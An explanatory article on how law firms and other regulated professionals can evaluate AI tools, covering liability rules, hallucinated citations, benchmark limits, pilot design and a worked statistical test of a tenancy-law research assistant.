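# Evaluating and assuring AI systems in law and other regulated professions

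## What regulated professions require of the tools they use

Evaluating an AI system for professional work means gathering evidence of how well it does a defined task, such as legal research or summarising a patient's notes. Assurance is the wider goal of having justified confidence that the system meets stated requirements in a stated use, on grounds that outsiders can inspect. Both matter most in regulated professions such as law, medicine, banking and audit, where a regulator sets the standards and can punish bad work whatever tool helped produce it.

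A lawyer in New York might ask an AI system to draft a brief, edit the result and file it with a court under their own signature. Of the thirty earlier cases the brief cites, one may not exist, because language models can produce plausible names and references for cases that were never decided. Another may be real but decide something different from what the brief claims. Both errors are called hallucinations, meaning output that is false, or that cites a source which does not exist or does not support it. A judge who finds one will expect the lawyer to explain it.

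This way of working is now common. In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI, up from 30% two years earlier, and more of them used ChatGPT than any product built for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 respondents; the two figures probably differ partly because of who answers such surveys. Most law firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians had at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, and 88% said independent validation and monitoring of a tool was important to adopting it. For finance, the British government's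 *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites 2024 findings that around 75% of firms surveyed by the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England used AI, but also a government survey from early 2025 that put the figure at 21% across the financial and real estate sectors.

### Why responsibility stays with the professional

In a regulated profession, the state, or a body acting under its authority, reserves certain work for qualified people, who accept duties that ordinary businesses do not have. A lawyer owes competence and confidentiality to the client and honesty to the court, and the duty to the court limits what the lawyer may do for the client. A regulator can fine, suspend or expel someone who breaks the rules, and a client who has lost money through careless work can sue.

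In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice titled *Misuse of AI*. The SRA reminded solicitors that AI has no separate legal personality and that they remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. Solicitors who put false citations before a court cannot defend themselves by saying they relied on AI.

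The SRA sets the standard and leaves each firm to decide how to check its tools. But its code also requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions and actions, including the decision to use a tool in client work. The vendor's assurance that the tool is accurate would be a weak justification, so a firm is in a better position if it has its own test results.

Under English civil law, too, professionals appear to remain responsible for their use of AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel with Ministry of Justice support, published a statement of how existing English law applies to harm from AI. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the ordinary duty of reasonable skill and care covers a professional's use of AI, and nobody can pass a non-delegable duty on to the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability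 for AI Harms* (2026) applies the same principles to medicine. Courts would still use the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow doctors would have acted the same way, and a hospital trust would keep its own duty to the patient when its staff use AI. These are lawyers' readings of old principles, and Burges Salmon notes that few AI liability cases have yet reached the courts.

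### Competence, supervision, verification and certification

The American Bar Association, which publishes model conduct rules for US lawyers, applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the opinion alongside the rules of the New York courts, where Williams works.

The ABA's ethics committee advised that, to be competent, lawyers should keep a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and it allowed them to draw on other people's expertise to do so. The committee said that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer may check less where earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

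That allowance means test results can save lawyers time. Without it, a lawyer must check everything by hand, which may take most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj named this problem the verification-value paradox in 2025. The allowance is also easy to misuse. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The same lawyer then uses a tool tuned to one state's law to draft filings for another state. In both cases, past success feels like a reasonable basis for relying on the tool, but it came from a different task.

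Technology-assisted review, in which software picks out the documents relevant to a lawsuit from a large collection, is one area of legal practice where lawyers have a sound basis for relying on a tool. They label a sample by hand, then calculate recall, the share of the relevant documents that the software found, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. Williams notes that courts have accepted the method based on such figures for over a decade. A brief drafted by AI is much harder to evaluate because there is no fixed collection of documents to sample from, lawyers may disagree about the right answer, and citing an invented case in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents.

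Supervisors may have to answer for work that others produce with AI tools. Under the SRA's code, solicitors remain accountable for the work of the people they manage and must make sure those people are competent to do it. If a trainee's AI-drafted submission reaches a court with false citations, the supervising solicitor may also have breached the rules.

A New York court rule in force since June 2026 contains a model text that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge does so, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did this review. People who represent themselves have the same duty as lawyers, without the training. According to Williams, the signature shows that the signer has taken personal responsibility, but it is no evidence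 that the signer was right to rely on the tool.

Earlier testing of a tool can reduce the verification the ABA's standard requires, but it does not reduce the New York duty to keep out fabricated authority. This conflict is smaller than it looks, because finding out whether a case exists takes little time and our lawyer can do it for all thirty. Evidence about the tool helps with questions that take more work, such as whether each case really supports the argument and whether the brief has missed a more important case. If checking those would take too much work, the lawyer can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts of the job that are easy to check, or check everything anyway. Williams adds the option of checking what one can, accepting the remaining risk and signing, and he warns that some of these choices may still leave the lawyer liable.

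### Appropriate reliance and the three quantities of risk

These duties require what researchers who study how people work with machines call "appropriate reliance", which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

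Counting how often people agree with a tool doesn't show whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. One lawyer accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 of the right answers and all 10 wrong ones. Both agree with the tool 90 times, but only the first catches its errors. An evaluation should therefore measure both how often people accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output.

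To decide how hard to check, a lawyer needs to know three things about a tool's failures on the task at hand. Williams takes them from engineering risk analysis: how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. For a single type of error they combine into a simple estimate:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

Here N is the number of outputs, p the share that contain the error, c the share of those errors that checking catches, and s the harm each uncaught error causes.

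Two tools with the same p can differ a good deal in risk. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give some realistic values for c. They planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and had AI systems look for them. A GPT-5-based checker that could search legal databases caught 52.8% of wrong page references and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings (a holding is what a court decided).

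Two tools could each get 50 in every 1,000 citations wrong and still pose different risks after a firm runs this checker over their work. If Tool A's errors are all wrong page numbers, about 24 survive, compared with about 8 of Tool B's if those are all misrepresented holdings. Tool A leaves almost three times as many errors in the finished work, but a wrong page number usually delays a reader by a few minutes, while a misstated holding can mislead a court about the law. Tool B is riskier if a misstated holding does more than 2.8 times the harm of a wrong page number, and few litigators would put the ratio that low.

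Small error rates also add up over a document. With Tool B, 0.84% of citations remain wrong after checking. If errors are independent, a brief with thirty citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one misstated holding.

These catch rates come from an automated checker tested mostly on errors the researchers created. People reviewing live work will catch errors at different rates, which only trials with professionals can establish. Across all error types, Liu and colleagues reported that the checker had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, of 55.0%. Those figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings pointed to a real error, so someone would have to read and dismiss the other six.

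This kind of checking cannot catch some errors. If a draft leaves out the controlling case, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Williams calls these errors of omission and argues that the only way to find one is to redo the research the tool was meant to do. For a reviewer who only reads the draft and looks up its citations, c is close to zero.

### Testing a model and testing a deployed system

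A firm can learn about a tool in several ways before anyone signs a brief. The vendor will probably start with a demonstration, running the system on a few inputs, usually chosen by the presenter, while the audience judges the results by eye. In a pilot, the intended users try the system on their own work for a limited time, with or without recording measurements. Williams complains that private pilots tend to leave no lasting record, so the next firm has to start over.

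A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. LegalBench, from 2023, has 162 legal reasoning tasks. An evaluation harness is the software and procedure that runs a system on a defined set of cases, grades every output by stated rules and keeps a record. A firm can run a harness on its own documents, which public benchmarks seldom resemble.

Confusingly, "harness" can also mean an agent harness, or scaffold, which is the set of tools and instructions around a model that lets it carry out a task in several steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

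Many products that lawyers buy use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) tested several retrieval models in every combination with several answer-writing models. It found that retrieval quality had the largest effect on overall performance, and it traced most hallucinations in such systems to a failure to fetch the right material. Two research products built on the same language model can therefore differ widely in reliability, and the model's score on a legal reasoning benchmark will not show which product has the better search.

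The firm needs to test the deployed configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, tools, data sources and settings that its lawyers will use. Its performance can still change after testing. Williams notes that a model's performance is often unstable within a single named version, and that a tool that never changes can start giving outdated answers when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. If a test report gives only a product name, with no version or date, a lawyer cannot tell whether the results apply to the system they are using.

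## Demonstrations, pilots and vendor claims

In a typical demonstration, the vendor uploads a contract, asks the system for the risky clauses, and gets a list within a minute. This shows the lawyers watching that the system can do the task at least once. They can also see whether it fits the way they work, for instance whether it runs inside Word, and if they try it themselves, they will find out whether they can operate it.

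The audience at a demonstration learns much less about how often a system goes wrong than about what it can do. The presenter may have picked the example because the system does well on it, and usually runs each input only once, although a language model can answer the same question differently on the next attempt. The audience also rarely has a reference answer, meaning a correct answer prepared beforehand, so it judges the output by how it reads. *Finding Ground Truth*, by the legal software vendor Filevine, gives an example of an error that is easy to miss this way. A system lists eight medical treatments, all correctly named and well cited, but the case contains ten, and the attorney needs the two it left out.

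A system that demonstrates well may still not be ready for a pilot. The Stanford Legal Design Lab spent two academic quarters of 2026 prototyping and testing legal help tools with its students. It reported that getting a project ready for a pilot would take much more data and technical work.

### What ten clean results are worth

Suppose a tool fails on 10% of tasks, and a firm watching a demonstration would notice every failure. The chance that the firm sees no failures in a ten-task demonstration is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

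The firm really wants to know the reverse: after ten clean results, how bad could the tool still be? The usual approach is to find the failure rate p at which ten clean results would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 26%

If a system handles ten cases without a failure, any failure rate up to about 26% is compatible with that evidence at 95% confidence. For n clean cases, the upper bound p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1%, a firm needs about 300 cases without a failure.

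| Cases, all clean | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Chance that a tool with a 10% failure rate does this well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | practically none |

These figures overstate how much a demonstration proves, because they assume that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the work the firm will give the tool. Ten confidentiality agreements written from one template are closer to one case than to ten. If the presenter chose the inputs, the calculation doesn't apply. With a tool that fails on 40% of contracts, a presenter who tries twenty beforehand can expect twelve good results, more than enough for a ten-contract demonstration.

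The audience also misses errors. If it notices only half of them, ten apparently error-free results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%.

A demonstration is quite good at exposing bad tools if the buyer picks the inputs. A tool that fails on half its tasks has about a 0.1% chance of completing ten without a failure, and one that fails on 30% has about a 3% chance. An hour with ten of the firm's own documents can therefore rule out a poor product before anyone spends weeks on it. It can also show that a product solves a problem the firm doesn't have, which an accuracy score would not show.

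### From vendor benchmarks to real past work

There are several steps between a demonstration and a thorough independent test. Zuva, a company that builds legal AI, ranks them by how much a buyer should trust the results.

A vendor's test of its own tool on its own benchmark is the weakest evidence for a buyer, because the vendor chose the tasks and the scoring and may have tuned the product to them. Developers still need these tests. By running the same 1,000 agreements through every release, they might discover that a new version has become better at finding assignment clauses and worse at finding change-of-control clauses.

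Guha, Zhang and colleagues show in *There is no free benchmark* how much the choice of test cases can matter. After an academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of test queries, the company replied that it had found an error rate of 10% in its internal tests. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders couldn't compare them because only the academics had published theirs. Another vendor, Paxton AI, announced accuracy above 94% on what it called the Stanford Hallucination Benchmark. The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues point out that this is so easy that even very simple models, which ignore word order, score almost perfectly.

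Running several tools on the same benchmark makes their scores comparable, but it still matters who wrote the test. For its *In-House Legal Bench*, the vendor GC AI compared its own assistant with others on prompts it had drafted itself. The way each system is run can also change the ranking. Guha and colleagues recall that Google once reported Gemini ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known general benchmark after using a non-standard prompting method. When testers ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher. Zuva adds that checklists tend to favor long answers, so a tool can win by mentioning everything even though a lawyer would prefer a short answer.

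Some comparisons also give the tasks to lawyers. Vals AI tested four legal tools and a group of lawyers on seven kinds of task. It had also evaluated a fifth product, Lexis+ AI, but LexisNexis withdrew it from the sections in the published study, which therefore shows scores only for the remaining vendors. In a contract-drafting test from September 2025 by the group Legal Benchmarks, the best AI tool scored 73.3% for reliability and the best human lawyer 70%, according to Law What's Next's *Evals & Benchmarking Legal AI with Anna Guo* (2026). On a test of thirty tasks, that gap would be one task. Such results depend heavily on which lawyers take part, and Zuva notes that the AI often gets carefully tuned instructions while the lawyers are just told to do the work.

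Zuva puts more weight on tests in which lawyers do the same work with one tool, with another and with none, because most legal AI still needs a person to check its output. A tool with lower raw accuracy can do better in these tests if its errors are easier to find.

Zuva ranks comparison with real past work highest. For example, a general counsel might have a tool repeat parts of a company review that an outside law firm did for an earlier deal, then compare the results with that firm's memos. Vendors can't tune a product to documents they have never seen. Confidentiality keeps nearly all such tests private, but it is much less of an obstacle for a firm testing a tool on its own closed files.

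Zuva's ranking is mostly based on what the tool is compared with, but who runs the test and decides what to publish matters just as much. A vendor could compare its product with excellent past work and publish only the flattering results. Buyers have better reasons to want accurate results, but Guha and colleagues argue that law firms also have a reason to keep them private, since knowing which tool works gives a firm an advantage over competitors.

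### Thomson Reuters's CoCoBench

Thomson Reuters, the company behind the legal research service Westlaw, tests its assistant CoCounsel Legal on its own benchmark, CoCoBench. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026), written by the person in charge of CoCounsel's reliability, introduced the benchmark. It has hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, each with supporting documents and a reference answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and the company says the work, including engineering, took over 15,000 hours.

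In one task, the system gets only an antitrust complaint against a client. It has to research the law on each claim and possible defence, then write a memo for the client. A former antitrust litigation partner at Kirkland & Ellis wrote the task. Software grades every run and checks whether each cited source supports the statement attached to it. Experienced attorneys review outputs for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for professional use.

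The first results came in August, when Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reported on 50 complex tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average. CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes. On nearly 40% of the tasks, the reviewing attorneys thought its answer was stronger than the expert-written reference answer.

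That impressive, large-scale demonstration shows that the system can sometimes do half a day's legal work or more in minutes and beat a specialist's version. But on more than 60% of the tasks the attorneys did not prefer its answer, and Alexander doesn't say how many of those answers were just as good, somewhat worse or unusable. The results therefore give no failure rate that a lawyer could use to decide how carefully to check a CoCounsel memo. Even if none of the fifty memos had contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

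The post refers readers to a longer technical article but doesn't itself state how many attorneys took part, whether they worked for the company, whether they knew which answer came from the machine, how often they disagreed, or how Thomson Reuters picked these fifty tasks from the hundreds it has. The eight minutes is the time the system took, and the post doesn't state how long a lawyer would need to check the result.

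The company's own published advice is a fair standard for judging the August study. Thomson Reuters (2025) told people testing legal research tools that around 100 questions are enough for a quick sense of direction, and that they should report a margin of error and hide from graders which system wrote each answer. It also recommended two graders per answer and a third to settle disputes, because its own attorneys disagreed about 25% of the time on complex answers. The company admitted that its teams don't follow every step in every test. The August study's smaller sample is understandable, since fifty six-hour tasks represent about 300 hours of legal work, but reporting a margin of error would have taken almost no extra work.

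CoCoBench also has a fixed core set of tasks, which lets the company compare one release with the next. Over time, though, developers may tune the product to those tasks without making it better at others. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) had listed rotating the test data among the company's methods, and the company may still do this outside the core set.

### How legal teams buy AI tools

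Legal Benchmarks published its Legal AI Evaluation Framework in 2026 to make legal teams' choice of AI tools more systematic. National Magazine's *A new playbook for legal AI*, written by a member of the project's steering committee, reports that 88% of legal teams are not committed to their current AI vendor and that 63% evaluate tools without IT or security staff. The article gives no source or sample size for these figures, so they are only a rough indication. An earlier report by the legal services company Axiom, summarised in beSpacific's *66% of Inhouse Lawyers Using ‘Raw’ Chatbots*, put the share of legal departments buying AI without IT at 87%. The two figures are far apart, but if either is roughly right, most legal teams choose these tools without IT.

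Leong's *52% of legal professionals find it difficult to evaluate legal AI vendors* reported a survey of 50 in-house legal professionals in January 2026. Nearly a quarter said they couldn't tell products apart, and another 16% (eight people) cited the gap between the demonstration and real use. One senior counsel found hallucinations and legal misstatements "nearly impossible to evaluate" without redoing the whole job by hand. The 22% who found evaluation easy had clear criteria, knew enough about AI to ask the right questions and could try the tool on their own work. The survey comes from Ivo, which sells contract-review software, and the post invites readers to schedule a demo.

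Many teams also seem unsure whether AI is worth what they spent on it. ABA Journal's *Legal teams unclear on whether AI is delivering value, new report says* reports on an Axiom survey in which every respondent planned to raise the AI budget anyway. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of in-house legal teams still stuck in pilot phase*, also based on Axiom data, reports that 53% put their efficiency gain at only around 11% to 20%. These estimates are impressions, and few teams are likely to have measured how long the same work took before they used AI.

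The Legal AI Evaluation Framework divides buying into three stages. The team first screens vendors using public documents and drops any that fail on security or data privacy. It then watches a demonstration that uses its own documents and use cases. Finally, it runs a pilot of at least four weeks, so that users encounter the unusual cases that come up in daily work. Along the way, the team applies eight criteria, including the reliability of the outputs and the cost of leaving the vendor. People from more than 100 organisations worked on the framework. It would probably improve on much current practice, but National Magazine gives no evidence yet that teams who use it choose better tools.

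According to PointOne's *The AI vendor selection playbook*, the law firm CRS had 45 experienced users compare five vendors on nine criteria before it chose the legal assistant Harvey. The users gave more than 6,000 pieces of feedback, or about 27 per user for each vendor. This feedback should show very well which product lawyers like working with. It would measure reliability only if someone had also checked the outputs against correct answers.

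A common benchmark would save each firm from starting from scratch, but the industry has struggled to agree on one. Litig's *AI Benchmarking* describes an attempt by the British legal technology group, which brought together law firms, suppliers, regulators and universities. Members found it hard to agree on numerical benchmarks, so they worked first on a common understanding, and the group launched a transparency charter in October 2025.

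### Turning a pilot into evidence

Lawyers asked about a tool after an informal pilot tend to remember when it saved them an afternoon, and they can't report errors they didn't notice. To learn how often the tool fails, the firm has to make some decisions before the pilot starts.

The first is which cases will count. Today's General Counsel's *The Model is Not the Answer* recommends using contracts the team has already reviewed, with known outcomes, and giving special attention to clauses where a mistake creates legal exposure, such as limits on liability. The tasks need to be narrow enough to mark. Grange's *How law firms can truly know if AI works* suggests replacing "contract review" with a task such as extracting payment terms from supplier contracts. Even narrow tasks vary a lot in difficulty. A basic system can find a clause stating that New York law governs the agreement, but working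 out the governing law from billing addresses and cross-references is much harder. A sample with only the easy kind would make the tool look better than it is.

Someone should write down the right answers before seeing the tool's output. These reference answers can be wrong too, and Thomson Reuters found cases where the AI was correct and the expert's answer was not. If the firm adjusts its prompts during the pilot, it also needs a second set of documents that it hasn't used to make those adjustments. Otherwise, Zuva warns, the pilot measures how well the team has fitted its prompts to the test documents.

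The record should contain every output, including those from tasks the lawyer gave up on, along with the product version, the instructions, the errors found and the time spent checking. The number of outputs alone is a misleading measure of how much evidence a pilot provides. Ten lawyers who each use a tool three times a day will produce 600 outputs in a four-week pilot, but if they check only one in ten against an independent answer, the firm has 60 cases from which to judge accuracy.

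The firm also needs a stopping rule, which sets in advance when the pilot ends and what result counts as a pass. Without one, a team will be tempted to continue until things look good. If it stops after ten good outputs in a row, a tool that fails on 10% of tasks will eventually pass, after about 19 tasks on average, and so will one that fails on 20%, after about 42. A sounder rule might be to run 60 cases chosen in advance and accept the tool only if it makes no serious error, which would put its failure rate below about 5%. But this rule would have a 45% chance of rejecting a good tool with a true failure rate of 1%. To avoid this, the firm can test more cases and allow a failure or two.

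All this takes time that a small firm may not have. If checking one output properly takes half an hour, checking 300 cases takes 150 hours of a lawyer's time, for one task and one version of the product. An informal pilot takes much less time and will quickly show whether people stop using the tool after a week or spend longer correcting drafts than they would have spent writing them. A pilot like this could be enough for a chronology that stays inside the firm, where Grange thinks looser accuracy may be acceptable. If the same chronology is going to court, the firm needs to know how often the tool gets a date wrong.

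## How an evaluation harness is built

When a vendor releases a new version of a tool, a firm that relied on a pilot has to start its testing over. An evaluation harness lets a firm repeat the same test. Most of the work is in writing the test cases and their correct answers, which the firm can reuse, so the second test takes much less work than the first.

In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published guidance that helps with parts of building an evaluation harness. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. A related guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), doesn't cover how to build your own evaluation, which a law firm usually needs to do. NIST's *The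 TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, is closer to what a firm needs because it gives a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation sets out its objectives, builds the tests, runs them and then questions what the results mean.

In this invented example, a housing-law practice represents tenants in one US state and handles about 2,000 research questions a year. It is considering an AI research assistant that searches statutes and court decisions and writes short answers with citations.

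### Defining the use and the threshold

The practice starts by writing down who will use the assistant and for what. Lawyers and supervised paralegals will ask it about the state's residential tenancy law, and a lawyer will read each answer before it affects a client. This excludes tenants using the assistant by themselves, a use that would need a separate test. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford student team that began with a tool for tenants who were days from a lockout. The students found that stressed users tended to trust polished output and couldn't tell whether it was right, so they redesigned the tool for legal aid staff.

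Before anyone sees the output, the practice also decides what result would be good enough. Suppose its lawyers would tolerate 25 serious errors a year getting past their review, and they expect to catch three quarters of them. The assistant can then make at most 100 serious errors in 2,000 answers a year, or 5%. The three-quarters figure is a guess until somebody measures it in a trial with professionals.

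Another Stanford team argued that a tool with 70% accuracy and mandatory attorney review might be safer than one with 95% accuracy and no review. If the two tools' errors are equally serious, the reviewed tool is safer only if attorneys catch more than five in six of its errors.

Williams argues that evaluation software should apply thresholds task by task, but that people outside the system have to choose them. The New York courts have set one for their own judges and staff, with a policy that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal research or writing. This amounts to a ban on using these tools for those tasks, whatever a particular tool's error rate.

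Our housing practice will accept the assistant only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the serious error rate lies below 5%. A single critical error will block the task in which it occurs until the practice has found the cause.

### Choosing the test cases

A test case here is one research question and any documents needed to answer it. In last year's log, 40% of questions from the practice's lawyers were about eviction notices and deadlines, 30% about repairs, 20% about rent and deposits, 9% about subsidised tenancies and 1% about illegal lockouts.

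The practice draws 260 questions from the first four groups, in proportion to how often each occurs. It draws them at random because lawyers choosing from memory would pick the memorable ones. The practice then adds 40 lockout questions, because a wrong answer could leave a family on the street overnight and a random set of 300 would contain only about three, too few to learn anything from. It sees only about twenty lockouts a year, so it has to go back through at least two years of files to find 40.

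The test cases should be as messy as the real work. If tenants send photographs of crumpled notices, the test should include some. Some questions should also omit a fact that decides the answer, such as the date the tenant received the notice, to test whether the system asks for it.

In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a harness much like this one for residential tenancy law in New South Wales, Australia. For each of 2,000 questions, they recorded whether a system should answer, ask for clarification, decline or refer the person to further help. They used 1,400 questions for development and 300 for checking settings, and kept the last 300 untouched for the final test. They put all questions about the same legal issue in the same group, so the developers could not tune the system on a near copy of a test question.

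### Writing answers and grading errors

As in a pilot, a lawyer writes the reference answers first. Each gives the conclusion, the authorities that support it, and any condition or exception that could change it. For a subsidised tenant who has received a notice to leave, the reference answer might include a notice rule from the subsidy programme that the ordinary tenancy statute doesn't mention.

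This preparation lets a harness catch omissions. Hagan and Al Haider give an example from a tool that interviewed disabled tenants and drafted letters to their landlords. When the conversation was long, the model could leave out the tenant's request to keep an emotional support animal, yet the letter still read as fluent and professional. A grader with a list of the tenant's requests would see at once that one was missing.

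Some tasks suit a rubric better. A Stanford team checking eviction notices wrote a rubric for each possible legal defect. Each rubric named the statute, the exact condition that should trigger a warning, the condition that should not, and the text the model had to quote as evidence. An earlier version that matched word patterns never got much above 20% accuracy.

The practice grades errors on three levels. A minor error, such as a misspelled party name, would not change the advice. A material error would change the advice or the client's next step if nobody caught it. A critical error could cause the client to lose their home or their case before anyone could correct it. The practice counts an answer as a material failure if it contains a material or critical error.

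Severity is worth grading separately because a good accuracy score can hide serious errors. Liang and colleagues defined seven "hard failures", including using law from the wrong jurisdiction, inventing citations, giving unsupported deadlines, and answering when the system should have asked a question. They tested five versions of a system, each with more safeguards than the last. The share of answers that reached the expected conclusion rose only slightly, from 82.3% to 84.0%, but the share with a hard failure fell from 20.7% to 5.7%. Two versions had the same accuracy but hard failure rates of 11.7% and 8.0%. All five used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the study is better evidence about how to measure than about how current products perform.

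Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluations of AI agents report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average, because an agent that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly.

### Freezing, running and recording

Before the test, the practice writes down the deployed configuration and freezes it until the test is over. The practice may not control every part of a commercial product, but it can at least ask the vendor not to change the version during the test, and it can finish the run within a day or two and record the dates.

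The software then asks the assistant all 300 questions and saves every output, including refusals and crashes. A refusal counts as a failure if the question had an answer and as a success if the assistant should have declined. Running the questions once is enough for a first estimate, though repeated runs would also show how much the answers vary.

Two people should grade at least some of the answers independently. In the Australian study, two legal experts graded every test response and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can do some of the grading, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

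The practice needs to keep everything that belongs in the record of a pilot, plus each reference answer, the grade, the grader's reason, and the threshold with the date the practice set it. Williams points out that someone may have to reconstruct in a sanctions hearing which version of a tool a lawyer used, with what prompt and documents.

### Reading the result

The assistant has 12 material failures in 300 cases, or 4%. Another 300 questions from the same practice might have produced 8 failures or 17, so the apparent pass may be due to chance.

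NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in the test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The practice already knows the first and needs to estimate the second. For small test sets, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian alternative. With p as the observed failure rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval has:

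centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 failures in 300 cases, the centre is 4.6% and the half-width is 2.3 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. The upper end is above 5%, so the claim that the assistant fails on under 5% of questions does not pass. The claim may still be true, but 300 cases are not enough to show it.

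To pass, the assistant could have made at most seven material failures. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about three times in four, so the practice had about a one-in-four chance of rejecting a tool that good. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the practice would need about 1,825 cases to bring the upper end of the confidence interval down to 5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends doing this kind of calculation before a test, while there is still time to add cases.

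The results by task are more useful than the average:

| Task | Share of real questions | Test cases | Material failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction notices and deadlines | 40% | 105 | 2 | 1.9% | 0.5–6.7% |
| Repairs | 30% | 79 | 1 | 1.3% | 0.2–6.8% |
| Rent and deposits | 20% | 52 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.3–10.1% |
| Subsidised tenancies | 9% | 24 | 4 | 16.7% | 6.7–35.9% |
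| Illegal lockouts | 1% | 40 | 4 | 10.0% | 4.0–23.1% |
| All test cases | 100% | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 2.3–6.9% |

The assistant is bad at subsidised tenancies. Even with only 24 cases, the lower end of the interval is above 5%. A lawyer who had seen only the 4% average might not check those answers more carefully than the rest. In the Australian study, hard failure rates also varied by topic, from 3.4% for the condition and use of the property to 9.1% for access, privacy and protection.

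No single task passes the 5% test either. Even with no failures, a task needs 73 cases before its Wilson interval is entirely below 5%. The rule of three gives about 60, because it sets only an upper limit. The choice of method matters more for small groups. The textbook interval for one failure in 52 runs from −1.8% to 5.7%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

Suppose two of the lockout failures were critical because the assistant left out the emergency route back into the home. Under its own rules, the practice cannot use the assistant for lockouts until it finds out why this happened. It might also exclude subsidised tenancies. The remaining 236 cases contain four failures, and the interval for the failure rate, 0.7% to 4.3%, would pass. But the practice chose this narrower use after seeing where the assistant failed, so it should confirm the result on new cases.

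### Reweighting and related cases

The 4% average has another problem. Lockouts make up 13% of the test cases but only 1% of the practice's real questions, so they count for far too much. To estimate the failure rate in real work, the practice multiplies each task's failure rate by its share of real questions and adds up the results:

0.40 × 1.9% + 0.30 × 1.3% + 0.20 × 1.9% + 0.09 × 16.7% + 0.01 × 10.0% ≈ 3.1%

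*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used the same approach on records of interviews with companies. Its classifier would label only 7% of paragraphs as about wages, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers sampled equally from ten bands of the classifier's scores, then weighted each band back to its real share of the paragraphs. Their estimates varied less than estimates from random sampling, especially for recall.

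Even after reweighting, the results don't support the claim that the failure rate is under 5%. The 260 randomly drawn cases contain eight failures, which gives an interval of about 1.6% to 6.0%, and the lockouts now have too little weight to change that interval much. The calculation also shows that subsidised tenancies make up 9% of the questions but account for nearly half of the failures expected in real work.

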